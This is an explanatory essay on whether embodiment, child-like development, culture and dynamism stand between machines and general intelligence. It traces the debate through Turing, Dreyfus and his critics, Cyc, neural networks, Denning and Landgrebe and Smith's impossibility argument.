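# Embodiment, development and culture as proposed barriers to artificial general intelligence

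## What exactly is said to stand between machines and general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. An office worker shows this kind of range when they read a contract, learn unfamiliar software and calm an angry customer in the same day. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Many attempts to build AGI now start from large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers usually train these models further with feedback and often connect them to images and tools.

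Some philosophers, biologists and computer scientists doubt that this approach leads to general intelligence, and a few doubt that any approach does. They argue that human intelligence comes from having a living body, growing up and belonging to a culture, so their objection is not about the size or speed of the machines. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case about the body. Others have since argued from biology, child development and anthropology.

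### The vocabulary

Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and acts, and which shapes how the system thinks. For example, someone who lifts a suitcase to find out whether the airline will charge extra is judging its weight with their arms and back. Engineers often use the word more broadly. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) applies "embodied" to any agent with a physical body that enables sensing and motor control, which includes a robot vacuum cleaner. The philosophical arguments also require that the body shape the system's thinking, since nobody disputes that an engineer can put a computer on wheels.

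Situated cognition is the view that people do part of their thinking through their surroundings, including tools and other people. For example, most adults can add a long column of figures on paper but would struggle to do it in their heads. A related idea, grounding, is the connection between symbols or internal states and the things in the world they are about, such as the connection between the word "hot" and hot stoves.

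A developmental history is the sequence of growth and learning through which an agent acquired its abilities. A child counts on her fingers before she adds in her head, and the finger-counting may be part of why the later skill works. Enculturation means acquiring a community's skills, norms and concepts by growing up in it or taking part in it. For example, adults in the same town mostly agree on how close to stand to a stranger in a lift, though nobody taught them a rule. Much of what people learn this way is tacit knowledge, which they show in what they do but cannot fully put into words, like a baker's feel for when the dough is ready.

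Dynamism, finally, is the continual change of brain, body and surroundings as they act on one another. This differs from running a fixed program, as a washing machine does. When two people carry a sofa down a staircase, each shifts their grip in response to the other, and neither could have planned the sequence in advance.

Embodiment, development and culture overlap, since a child develops in a body and within a culture. They are still separate candidates for what machines lack, and one could matter a great deal while the others hardly matter at all.

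### Whether physical skill counts

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it includes physical skill. One has to know which definition applies before asking whether a machine needs a body to reach general intelligence.

The most cited attempt to organise definitions of AGI is *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI", from Google DeepMind. In it, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. One is that a definition should focus on cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills, and leave out physical tasks. In their view, the ability to do physical work makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They add that a body might still be necessary for building the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require.

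In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that the exclusion of physical tasks from general intelligence is unexplained. They say that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones, and that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement. The criticism seems fair. Morris and colleagues observe that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that robots lag behind other AI, but slower progress in robotics is no reason to leave physical skills out of the concept.

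*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. It scores systems on ten abilities, each worth ten per cent. It leaves out motor skills and touch because the score is meant to reflect the mind alone, and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%. It lost the other 43 points entirely on cognitive abilities, including all ten points for storing new long-term memories.

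The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from one standard version of the theory, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities. Because the theory covers both the mind and its sensors, Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose where to draw the line between them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a definition of this kind requires parity across the full cognitive profile, so a deep gap in one ability is enough to fail. If the definition had included touch and movement, no system without a body could have passed.

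DeepMind's position has since shifted a little. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) include motor control, the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, among the abilities that make up their ten faculties. They leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of the detailed list because they consider the importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour unclear.

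Other definitions put physical work at the centre. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen among his five tests. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes the goal of "Physical AGI", a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and embodiments, and learns the skills it lacks without being redesigned for each task.

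Definitions like these make a body necessary only because they include physical tasks. That doesn't establish the philosophical thesis that a body has to shape thinking from the start. Suppose a company finished building a mind in a data centre and then attached a robotic arm. If the resulting system could make coffee in any kitchen, it would pass Wozniak's test, and it would also count heavily against that thesis. The definitions of Morris and of Hendrycks don't require physical tasks, which leaves the claim worth debating, that a system without a body will fall short at reasoning, language or planning too.

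### The form of the argument

Write F for the feature that machines supposedly lack. Spelled out, an argument that F is a barrier contains three claims:

1. Human intelligence depends on F (the dependence claim).
2. Any general intelligence, human or not, must have F (the necessity claim).
3. No machine can have F (the irreproducibility claim).

Together, these claims imply that no machine can be generally intelligent, but the necessity and irreproducibility claims are enough to imply this without the dependence claim. The dependence claim is instead offered as a reason to believe the necessity claim, and the dispute is mostly about how good a reason it is. This is awkward for the sceptics, because experiments on gesture, observations of infants and comparisons between cultures are primarily evidence about human beings, and so about dependence.

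Someone who rejects one of these claims is left with a weaker conclusion. If general intelligence needs a body but engineers can build a suitable one, the body is a design requirement, and engineers would have to build the robot and perhaps raise it as people raise a child. Someone who accepts that human intelligence depends on a living body, and that no machine can have one, but denies that general intelligence needs one, can conclude only that machines will not be intelligent in the way people are. Those machines might still do everything that Hendrycks and colleagues test for.

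The usual comparison with flight shows how the three claims differ. Let F be flapping, feathered wings. The dependence claim is true, since a pigeon with clipped flight feathers stays near the ground. The necessity claim is false because airliners fly with rigid metal wings. The irreproducibility claim is also false because engineers have built small machines that fly by flapping, although they didn't need these machines to design airliners.

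If F is instead an upward force that balances the flyer's weight, the pigeon still depends on F, and the necessity claim is now true, because anything heavier than air needs that force to hold its height. The pigeon depends on both its feathers and this force, but only the force is necessary for every such flyer. The pigeon's dependence on its feathers doesn't itself show that other flyers can do without them.

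When critics say that human thought depends on the body, they leave open whether all intelligence needs a body, as flight needs lift, or can do without one, as flight can do without feathers. The comparison with aeroplanes does not answer this, although defenders of AI sometimes write as if it did. The comparison is also imperfect because an airliner cannot land on a twig or refuel on seeds. Anyone who means by "flight" everything a pigeon does in the air will say that aircraft still fall short, and the disagreement over Wozniak's coffee is of the same kind.

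### A sample of one

Engineers could tell that flight requires lift but not feathers partly because they could study other flying animals, such as bats, which have no feathers, and insects, which have no bones. They also came to have a theory of lift in which birds have no special role. General intelligence has no second example that everyone accepts, and no theory as well established. In a paper on measuring machine intelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence".

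Humans are the only known case of general intelligence, and all generally intelligent beings so far have had bodies, childhoods, languages and blood. Studying these shared traits more closely will not show which of them general intelligence requires. Other animals help little. A dog has a body and a puppyhood but no general intelligence, which shows that these things are not enough, but not whether they are needed. Differences between people help somewhat more. If someone who has never had a certain sense or limb becomes a competent adult, then that sense or limb is not necessary even for humans. But such cases cannot show whether a body is necessary, because nobody has ever grown up without one.

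The most direct recent attempt to deal with having only one known example of general intelligence is by Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes twenty-three "structural constraints" on general intelligence and examines six in depth, including embodiment and cultural transmission. Bakshi accepts the sample of one as unavoidable and tries to manage it with a rule. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. A feature counts as a constraint only if a system without it would fail to meet that definition across some non-trivial class of domains. He also requires support for each constraint from at least two independent research traditions, and he draws on four: AI research, anthropology, law and economics.

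The rule is right but hard to apply. To know that a system without a body would fail in some class of domains, one must either have seen such a system fail for that reason or have a theory that predicts the failure. Requiring support from independent traditions does not solve this, because anthropologists, lawyers and economists all study the same species. The law of assault, for instance, presupposes a person with a body, as Bakshi observes, because everyone who has sued for assault has had one. Agreement between such disciplines strengthens the dependence claim but not the necessity claim.

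Bakshi considers the strong view, on which no system without a body could ever be generally intelligent, and judges that the evidence so far does not support it. He settles for the moderate view that bodily grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone does not. He also concedes that it is harder to show that taking part in cultural transmission is necessary than to show that having the products of culture is. He keeps both embodiment and cultural participation on his list, although by his stated rule they should count as unproven. He does, however, describe the whole list as a map of candidates rather than a closed catalogue.

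The optimists are also reasoning from one example. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will turn out to be irrelevant to artificial systems, but that is also a guess. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sensibly argue that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, which a definition should not settle in advance.

A single machine that reached general intelligence without a body would refute the claim that a body is necessary, but a long run of bodiless machines that fell short would not prove it, since they might all have failed for some other reason.

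### Which machines

The word "machine" in the irreproducibility claim also needs defining, because proposed barriers differ in which machines they cover. The narrowest kind applies only to present designs, such as an LLM that stops learning when its training ends, and the next design can remove it. Bakshi's main conclusion, that no single architectural advance and no continuation of scaling by itself will produce AGI, has roughly this scope. A broader claim covers every digital computer, whatever program it runs and whatever equipment its builders attach. To defend it, a critic has to find something that computation itself cannot supply, and test results from current models are not enough. The broadest claim covers any artefact, including non-digital devices and laboratory-grown tissue.

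Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, had to decide what should count as a machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He first wanted to allow "every kind of engineering technique" in building the machine, while excluding "men born in the usual manner". But a biologist might one day rear a complete human being from a single skin cell. Turing thought this would be a great feat, but that nobody would call it constructing a thinking machine, so he admitted only digital computers. He was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", rather than whether the computers of 1950 would.

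The skin-cell example is still a problem for the largest claim. If engineers grew a living body, raised it in a family and sent it to school, a critic could hardly say that it lacked a body, a childhood or a culture. The critic could only object that it was no longer a machine, which would be a dispute about what "machine" means. The claim about digital computers, which Turing set out to deny, is more interesting.

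### Turing's two routes

Turing had already granted the sceptics a strong claim, that intelligence depends on society. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he remarked that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, but he did not treat this as a barrier to machine intelligence.

In his 1950 paper, Turing took the same side on physical skill as Morris and Hendrycks later did. He wrote that the typed game draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

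On development, Turing took the opposite position. Programming an adult mind by hand looked too slow to him, since he reckoned that about sixty people working at his own rate would need fifty years. He noted that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again, much as evolution does but faster. Turing recommended a childhood because it would save labour, and did not argue that intelligence is impossible without one.

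Turing expected the machine's education to differ from a human child's. It would have no legs, so no one could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and other children would make fun of it at school. These differences did not worry him much. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

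Keller's case supports a weaker conclusion than Turing drew from it. It shows that a person can be educated without sight or hearing after the first year or two of life. But her teacher spelled words into her hands, and she could walk, eat and touch the things the words referred to, so an embodiment theorist can accept everything Turing said about her.

At the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing suggested two ways to begin. Researchers could start with a very abstract activity, such as playing chess, or they could give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both. The first LLMs followed neither approach and learned English from text alone.

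## Why did Hubert Dreyfus think a computer would need a human body?

Most AI researchers of the 1960s followed the more abstract of Turing's two suggestions and wrote programs that played games, proved theorems and solved puzzles. Brey (2001) recounts that Herbert Simon, a leading figure in the field, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do any task a human could by 1985, though Simon expected a flexible artificial mind to arrive long before flexible artificial hands, eyes and legs.

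Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought it might be impossible to build a mind first and attach a body afterwards. He argued for this in a 1967 article, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", and then in a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In the book, he reasoned that this approach would fail if logical, detached thinking grew out of bodily skills and continued to depend on them. He also found it ironic that computers had so far done brilliantly at logic, which people had once thought uniquely human, but badly at recognising patterns, which animals can do too.

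Dreyfus thought machines lacked a body that moves itself around and has a stake in what happens. He was writing about digital computers, which represent information in elements with two possible states, such as on and off, and work in separate steps. The programs he criticised relied mostly on facts and rules that people had written by hand. Descartes had argued in the seventeenth century that a machine would eventually meet a situation for which it had no suitable part. Dreyfus did not rely on this argument, because a modern computer can be in so many states that it might never run out of responses.

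### The argument in steps

Dreyfus spreads his reasoning over three chapters. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. People recognise things by anticipating a whole, and the whole tells them what the details are.
2. This anticipation is a bodily skill, and people do not exercise skills by following rules.
3. What is relevant in a situation depends on people's bodily needs and shared way of life, and nobody can list it in advance.
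4. All intelligent behaviour depends on these abilities.
5. A digital computer can only apply explicit rules to separate, definite pieces of information, so it cannot have these abilities.
6. Therefore a digital computer cannot behave intelligently, except on problems narrow enough for someone to spell out completely.

In steps 1 to 3, Dreyfus argues that human intelligence needs a body and a way of life (the dependence claim). In step 4 he moves from this to the necessity claim, and in step 5 he adds the irreproducibility claim for digital computers. He gives many examples for the first three steps but much less support for the fourth.

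### Wholes before details

Dreyfus observes that a hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and may look like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. The viewer doesn't first identify the film and then work out what kind of apple it is.

Speech works in a similar way. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger reported that machines could learn to distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns, but became unreliable when their builders added more. One difficulty was that people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds, depending on the meaning they expect.

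The process is easiest to notice when it fails. Someone who reaches for water and gets milk by mistake tastes neither at first. Once they think of milk, they can tell whether it is fresh or sour. They think of milk rather than petrol because they are having a meal, which limits what they expect to find in the glass.

Dreyfus conceded that a programmer could make a computer try one hypothesis after another and keep the one that best fitted the data. He thought this fell far short of the human process, in which expectations and sensations are both vague at first and sharpen each other. That may have been true of the programs he knew, but he gives little reason to think a better program couldn't match the human process.

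### Skill without rules

A learner driver thinks about the clutch, the mirror and the gear stick, but after enough practice stops consulting the instructions. Dreyfus thought that the driver's body had by then learned a flexible pattern of movement that suits many situations, and that the driver was not still following the same rules unconsciously.

Dreyfus suggests that such a skill could begin when someone waves a hand about at random, touches something and finds this satisfying. They can then repeat the action without calculating where the hand or the object is. A physicist could describe the movement with equations, but the person doesn't need the equations to make it.

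MIT's programmers, by contrast, had to calculate where to send their robot arm. This was hard partly because two places can be close together in space but take very different movements to reach. For example, people do not scratch their backs by continuing the movement that scratches an ear.

Dreyfus's best example is a blind man's cane. If the man runs his hand along it, he notices its weight and smoothness. While he walks with it, he notices the kerb instead and is no longer aware of the changing pressure in his palm. Dreyfus takes this partly from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that people absorb their tools as parts of themselves. Dreyfus adds that bodily skills carry over from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface by hand, by foot or by eye.

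### How people find the fact that matters

Dreyfus explains what is now often called the relevance problem with an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A program for betting on horses could use the facts listed in a racing paper, such as each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a bettor who reads in an obituary that a jockey's mother died yesterday may sensibly change the bet.

A programmer could enter the fact that people often perform badly after a death in the family, but would be unlikely to label it as useful for betting on horses, because it bears on countless other things. If the program retrieved everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it would turn up irrelevant facts about centaurs. If it checked every stored fact, it would never finish, and if it skipped some, it might miss the relevant one.

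Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem because they don't start with neutral facts. The bettor wants to win and knows from experience what it is to try hard and fail, so he notices anything that threatens the jockey's effort.

Dreyfus argues that human needs are not like a utility function, the list of goals and priorities that an engineer might say is all a program needs. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman before he met her, but afterwards he does, and he feels that he was missing her all along. Culture also shapes needs, even instinctive ones. A fixed list of goals therefore describes a person poorly, though it may still be good enough for a machine.

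### Finding a chair

A tired walker enters an unfamiliar garden and looks for somewhere to sit. A 1960s program might define a chair as a seat with four legs and a back. It would reject a beanbag and a tree stump but accept a doll's house chair. Its programmer could correct each mistake, but would soon find another object that the definition misclassified.

On Dreyfus's account, a walker sees a tree stump as a seat before noticing the moss on it. The walker knows from years of sitting down what height suits human knees, but could not state a rule for it. The stump stands out as a seat because the walker's legs hurt, whereas a gardener with a mower would see an obstacle. The walker would leave an antique chair behind a rope alone, having learned from other people how to behave around such things.

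The example is persuasive about the walker. But to find things that people can sit on, a system needs information about human bodies, and it isn't obvious that it also needs to have one. A cat owner can predict which shelf the cat will curl up on without being able to fit there.

### What Dreyfus did not rule out

Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an intelligent artificial agent with a body, if they used components sufficiently like those of a human being. But he denied that a digital computer running rules of thumb could be such an agent, even with wheels and arms.

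In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart still held that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body more or less like ours and an upbringing in a society more or less like ours. These requirements are demanding, but engineers might one day build a device that meets them. Critics who cite Dreyfus to show that no machine could be intelligent are claiming more than he did.

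### Papert and the ping-pong robot

Dreyfus's colleagues in AI did not welcome his advice. In the MIT memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, the mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) accused him of almost always getting his facts wrong. Papert also mentioned that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

Dreyfus had doubted that a computer could control an arm quickly enough to play ping-pong. Papert replied that engineers routinely calculate whether an arm can reach a moving ball in time, and that philosophy has nothing to add to the calculation. He accepted that the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, on whom Dreyfus relied, had exposed the weakness of crude models of human behaviour, but argued that computers do not have to work like those models.

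Papert made a more general objection, that introspection tells us little about how our brains work and nothing about how a machine must work to get the same result. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. This counts against the first two steps of Dreyfus's argument, which rely heavily on how perception and skill feel. An experienced driver may not be aware of any rules, but the driver's brain may still compute something quite rule-like. In his book, Dreyfus answered that there was no evidence for this unconscious computing. That was a fair challenge to anyone who claimed to know how the brain works, but it doesn't help to show that a computer must fail.

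Papert also complained that Dreyfus would consider the most obvious algorithm for a task, find that it failed and conclude that no algorithm could succeed. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a machine with a million times their capacity might do.

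The horse-racing argument, which appeared after Papert's memo, has the same weakness. It shows that retrieving facts by topic and checking them all one by one are both bad ways to find what is relevant, but there might be better ways. Papert did not suggest one, and programmers at the time had none that worked across everyday life.

### Williams and the artificial organism

The British philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He was only slightly more patient than Papert. Williams thought that Dreyfus mixed up two kinds of ability. One kind, such as telling the essential from the inessential, is part of solving a problem, so saying that machines lack it merely restates that they fail without explaining why. The other kind consists of experiences, such as the feeling that a problem suddenly falls into place. A machine may well be unable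 to have these, but Dreyfus had not shown that it needs them.

Williams also asked why Dreyfus discussed only complete human beings, when a machine might match a simpler animal or a recognisable part of human intelligence. He wanted experiments on partial abilities, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks later took a somewhat similar approach by building insect-like robots.

His most interesting objection starts from Dreyfus's concession that engineers could construct an artificial organism that behaved intelligently. If they did, they would understand how its physical structure produced its behaviour. Even if the organism worked by continuous quantities rather than digital steps, a digital computer could run a sufficiently precise theory of it as a model. So if Dreyfus allows the organism, he needs a further reason to exclude the computer.

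I think Dreyfus would struggle to answer this objection. A simulated organism could have a simulated body, simulated needs and a simulated environment. The rules in its program would describe how tissue behaves rather than what a chair is.

Dreyfus answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in June 1974. He denied that he had tried to prove AI impossible. He said he had found that programs succeeded when a few clearly defined facts mattered and failed when anything might matter. To understand "The book is in the pen", for example, one has to know that books fit inside playpens but not fountain pens. In a James Bond film, though, the book might be in the fountain pen.

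Dreyfus gave two programs from MIT as further evidence. Terry Winograd's program could discuss a small world of coloured blocks, but Eugene Charniak's could not handle a single episode of a children's story, because the story involved owning, giving and wanting. Dreyfus concluded that intelligence cannot be divided into separate pieces. The philosopher John Haugeland, writing in his support, suggested that the brain might not have separable working parts, in which case a digital simulation might be impossible even in principle.

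Williams apologised for calling the argument a proof, but he kept his objections. He pointed out that Dreyfus had again said nothing about simpler animals, and he asked whether, on Haugeland's view, anyone could understand an organism well enough to make one. Neither letter explains why engineers could build an artificial organism but could not simulate it. Haugeland's suggestion would explain this if true, but he offered it as a conjecture.

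### Cyc, or common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, agreed with Dreyfus that programs failed because they lacked common sense. To supply it, his team began in the 1980s to enter everyday knowledge into a database called Cyc, including facts too obvious to print in an encyclopedia. Dreyfus (1992), in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, gives the example that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Lenat put the project's chance of success at 60 per cent.

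Dreyfus thought Lenat's database of facts would fail. He took an example from Lenat: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader knows that Mary wants the dog. If the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it," the reader would know that "it" meant the window. Dreyfus suggested that readers understand this by imagining what they would feel and do in Mary's place, rather than by looking up facts about dogs and glass. He also noted that a database takes longer to search as it grows, whereas a person who knows more about a subject usually finds the relevant fact more easily.

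In a television programme about AI, Lenat's side replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings, social skills and a body that had an inside and an outside and that other people could move around. He thought her imagination could draw on all of these while she listened.

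This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument less definite. In 1972 Dreyfus had emphasised looking, touching and handling tools. Madeleine managed without much of that, and it is hard to say how little body would be enough. In *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), the sociologist Harry Collins accepted Dreyfus's predictions but found faults in the reasoning behind them.

Dreyfus was largely right about Cyc. After 40 years, it contained 25 million entries and still did not give programs the common sense of an expert, according to the computer scientist Peter Denning. This is good evidence that people cannot write out common sense as a list of facts, but it leaves open whether a computer could acquire it in another way.

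### Networks that learn from examples

Neural networks offered another way. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. To train one to recognise chairs, an engineer shows it pictures and uses a procedure that adjusts the connections to reduce its errors. The engineer doesn't have to define a chair. Dreyfus welcomed this method when it returned to favour in the 1980s, and saw it as confirming that intelligent behaviour does not require a theory of the subject.

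It also weakens step 5 of his original argument. A digital computer running a neural network follows exact rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about chairs. Dreyfus had shown that people struggle to write rules about chairs, and had inferred that a digital computer could not acquire the skill of recognizing them. That inference fails once a computer can learn to classify chairs using only general rules for adjusting numbers.

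In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988), he and his brother turned to the question of how a network should extend what it has learned to new cases. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 8 and asks for the next number. Most people say 16, because each number is double the last, but 14 also fits if the gaps grow by two each time. A network that answers 14 has still generalised, though in a way the teacher did not expect.

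Any finite set of examples can be generalised in more than one way, so a network needs some preference for one generalisation over another. Its designer can build in a preference that suits a particular task, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus object that the common sense then belongs to the designer and will not help the network in a different context. They argue that if the network is to learn from its own experience how to generalise as people do, it must share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body with similar movements and a similar vulnerability to injury.

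This is a better argument than the one from rules, because every learning system has to generalise somehow. It also matters for AGI, because a machine can calm an angry customer only if the customer finds its response reasonable, and an intelligent Martian with quite different instincts might do that badly.

But it doesn't follow that the machine must have a body like the customer's. Having our needs is one way to share our sense of what is reasonable. Another might be to learn from a very large record of what people have said and done, which already reflects their choices. Developers of LLMs also use human feedback to favour some answers over others. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would say that the trainer is then supplying the common sense. That is partly true, but parents and teachers also supply much of a child's common sense. The important test is whether the system responds sensibly in situations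 its trainers did not foresee, and engineers can run that test without first settling whether the system has a body.

### Denning on what cannot be encoded

Dreyfus's argument still has defenders. In 2020 the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland applied it to modern machine learning, arguing that computers cannot reach general intelligence because they are not in the world. Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, traces the trouble with AI to two ideas he attributes to Turing: that intelligence can exist without a body, and that conversation can test for it.

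The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, sets out the main argument. Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning cannot capture:

- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and the environment
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills
- social and historical culture

His reason is what he calls the representation problem. A computer can process only what is encoded in a physical form, such as a pattern of bits. Tacit knowledge cannot be encoded, so a computer cannot process it. A great violinist, for instance, can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how.

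The argument depends on what "encode" means. The violinist cannot encode her skill if that means putting it into words or rules, but a computer does not need her to. If encoding means recording something in a form that a machine can use, a microphone can encode her playing, and cameras and sensors can record how she moves the bow. Engineers have to choose what to record, how to represent it and what to count as success, but nobody has to understand the skill first. A learning procedure can then adjust a network until it produces similar movements or sounds. If this works, the machine stores the skill as numbers that nobody wrote and perhaps nobody can explain.

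A machine can learn a skill from examples without anyone encoding the knowledge beforehand, but the examples must contain enough information about the skill. A sound recording may not reveal how hard the violinist pressed the bow, and a transcript may leave out the glance that showed a remark was a joke. Some human knowledge may leave too little evidence for a machine to learn it. But that would depend on the skill, the sensors and the amount of data, and it does not follow from the knowledge being tacit.

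Denning accepts that neural networks will form a kind of machine tacit knowledge that people cannot understand. If so, a digital computer can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words. He can still argue that this knowledge will differ from ours, which is close to what Dreyfus and Dreyfus said about generalising as humans do. He also says that a robot without a biological body cannot grasp how a musician feels while playing. That claim is about the robot's experience, and even if it is true, the robot might still learn to play the violin.

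## Can a computer reproduce a mind that is always changing?

Denning's objection was about what a computer can store. Other critics start from dynamism, the idea that the mind is always changing, and some conclude that a computer could never reproduce such a mind, however much data it stored.

### Two ways to steady a steam engine

In a dynamical system, how fast each quantity changes depends on the current values of the others. The numbers of foxes and rabbits on an island form a dynamical system, because foxes eat rabbits and go hungry when rabbits are scarce. Mathematicians often describe such systems with differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change at any moment.

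In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that people and animals are dynamical systems rather than digital computers. He illustrated the difference with an old engineering problem. A steam engine that drives a factory's looms speeds up when workers disconnect a loom and slows down when they connect one. The looms need a steady speed, so something has to keep adjusting the valve that lets in the steam.

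A program could do this in steps:

1. Measure the speed of the engine.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and go back to step 1.

The governor usually credited to James Watt does the same job without any of these steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the valve a little. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. If θ is the angle of the arms from the spindle, then

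d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction in the hinges. The spin throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction damps the swing. The engine's speed also depends on θ, because the arms move the valve. Van Gelder called this two-way dependence "coupling" and thought a mind might be coupled to its surroundings in a similar way.

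He also argued that nothing in the governor represents anything else, so "it cannot be computational" (quoted in Murphy, 2015). On the usual view, computers work by manipulating symbols that represent things. The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed, as Tonneau recounts, because the angle of the governor's arms seems to represent the engine's speed. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, suggests that embodied thinking resembles an analog computer, which calculates with continuous quantities instead of digits. His model is the MONIAC, a machine that simulated a national economy with flowing water.

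Dynamical models have had some success in explaining human behaviour. If you wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and then speed up, they eventually switch to mirror image. When you slow down again, the parallel movement becomes possible only well below the speed at which it broke down. The American scientist Scott Kelso and his colleagues explained both facts with an equation for one quantity, the difference in timing between the fingers. Their explanation does not require the brain to calculate when to switch. Psychologists have since applied similar models to decisions, working memory and the mistakes infants make when reaching for hidden toys.

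None of this shows that a computer could not have a mind. Van Gelder took no position on artificial minds, and researchers in his tradition routinely use digital computers to work out what their equations predict. An electronic controller can regulate an engine too, so the governor is a poor example of something computers cannot do. The computer scientist Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, thought a full account of the mind would need both dynamical and computational ideas. To argue from van Gelder's account that computers cannot have minds, a critic has to find something about changing systems that a computer cannot reproduce.

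### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim to have found it. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company whose systems help to process insurance claims, and Barry Smith is a philosopher who works on how to organise scientific data. Their book first appeared in 2022, and the second edition keeps its core argument, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In outline:

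1. Engineers can build a machine that meets a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts the machine's behaviour well enough.
2. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and body.
3. Nobody can produce a good enough mathematical model of a complex system.
4. A computer can run only what someone can model mathematically.
5. So nobody can build a computer with human-level intelligence.

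Landgrebe and Smith call a model "adequate" if its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand, and "synoptic" if engineers could use it to build the system or imitate its behaviour. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which people can predict using mathematics and logic. In a reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) write that a nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control.

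They list seven features of complex systems, which in plain words are:

- The system evolves. Parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear.
- Its parts interact in ways that depend on what they are. Mass and velocity are enough to predict colliding billiard balls, but each kind of protein in a cell has its own job, which may change.
- Several physical forces act in it at once, and their effects overlap.
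- It is non-ergodic, which means that averaging over its possible states does not reveal the path it will take. For example, the average winnings of a thousand gamblers on one evening do not predict one gambler's next thousand evenings, since someone who goes broke has to stop.
- Energy from outside drives it, so it does not settle into equilibrium. Food does this for an animal.
- It depends on context. The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving, and so does the range of states it can be in.
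- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

On their view, any one of these features makes a system complex, and human intelligence has all seven.

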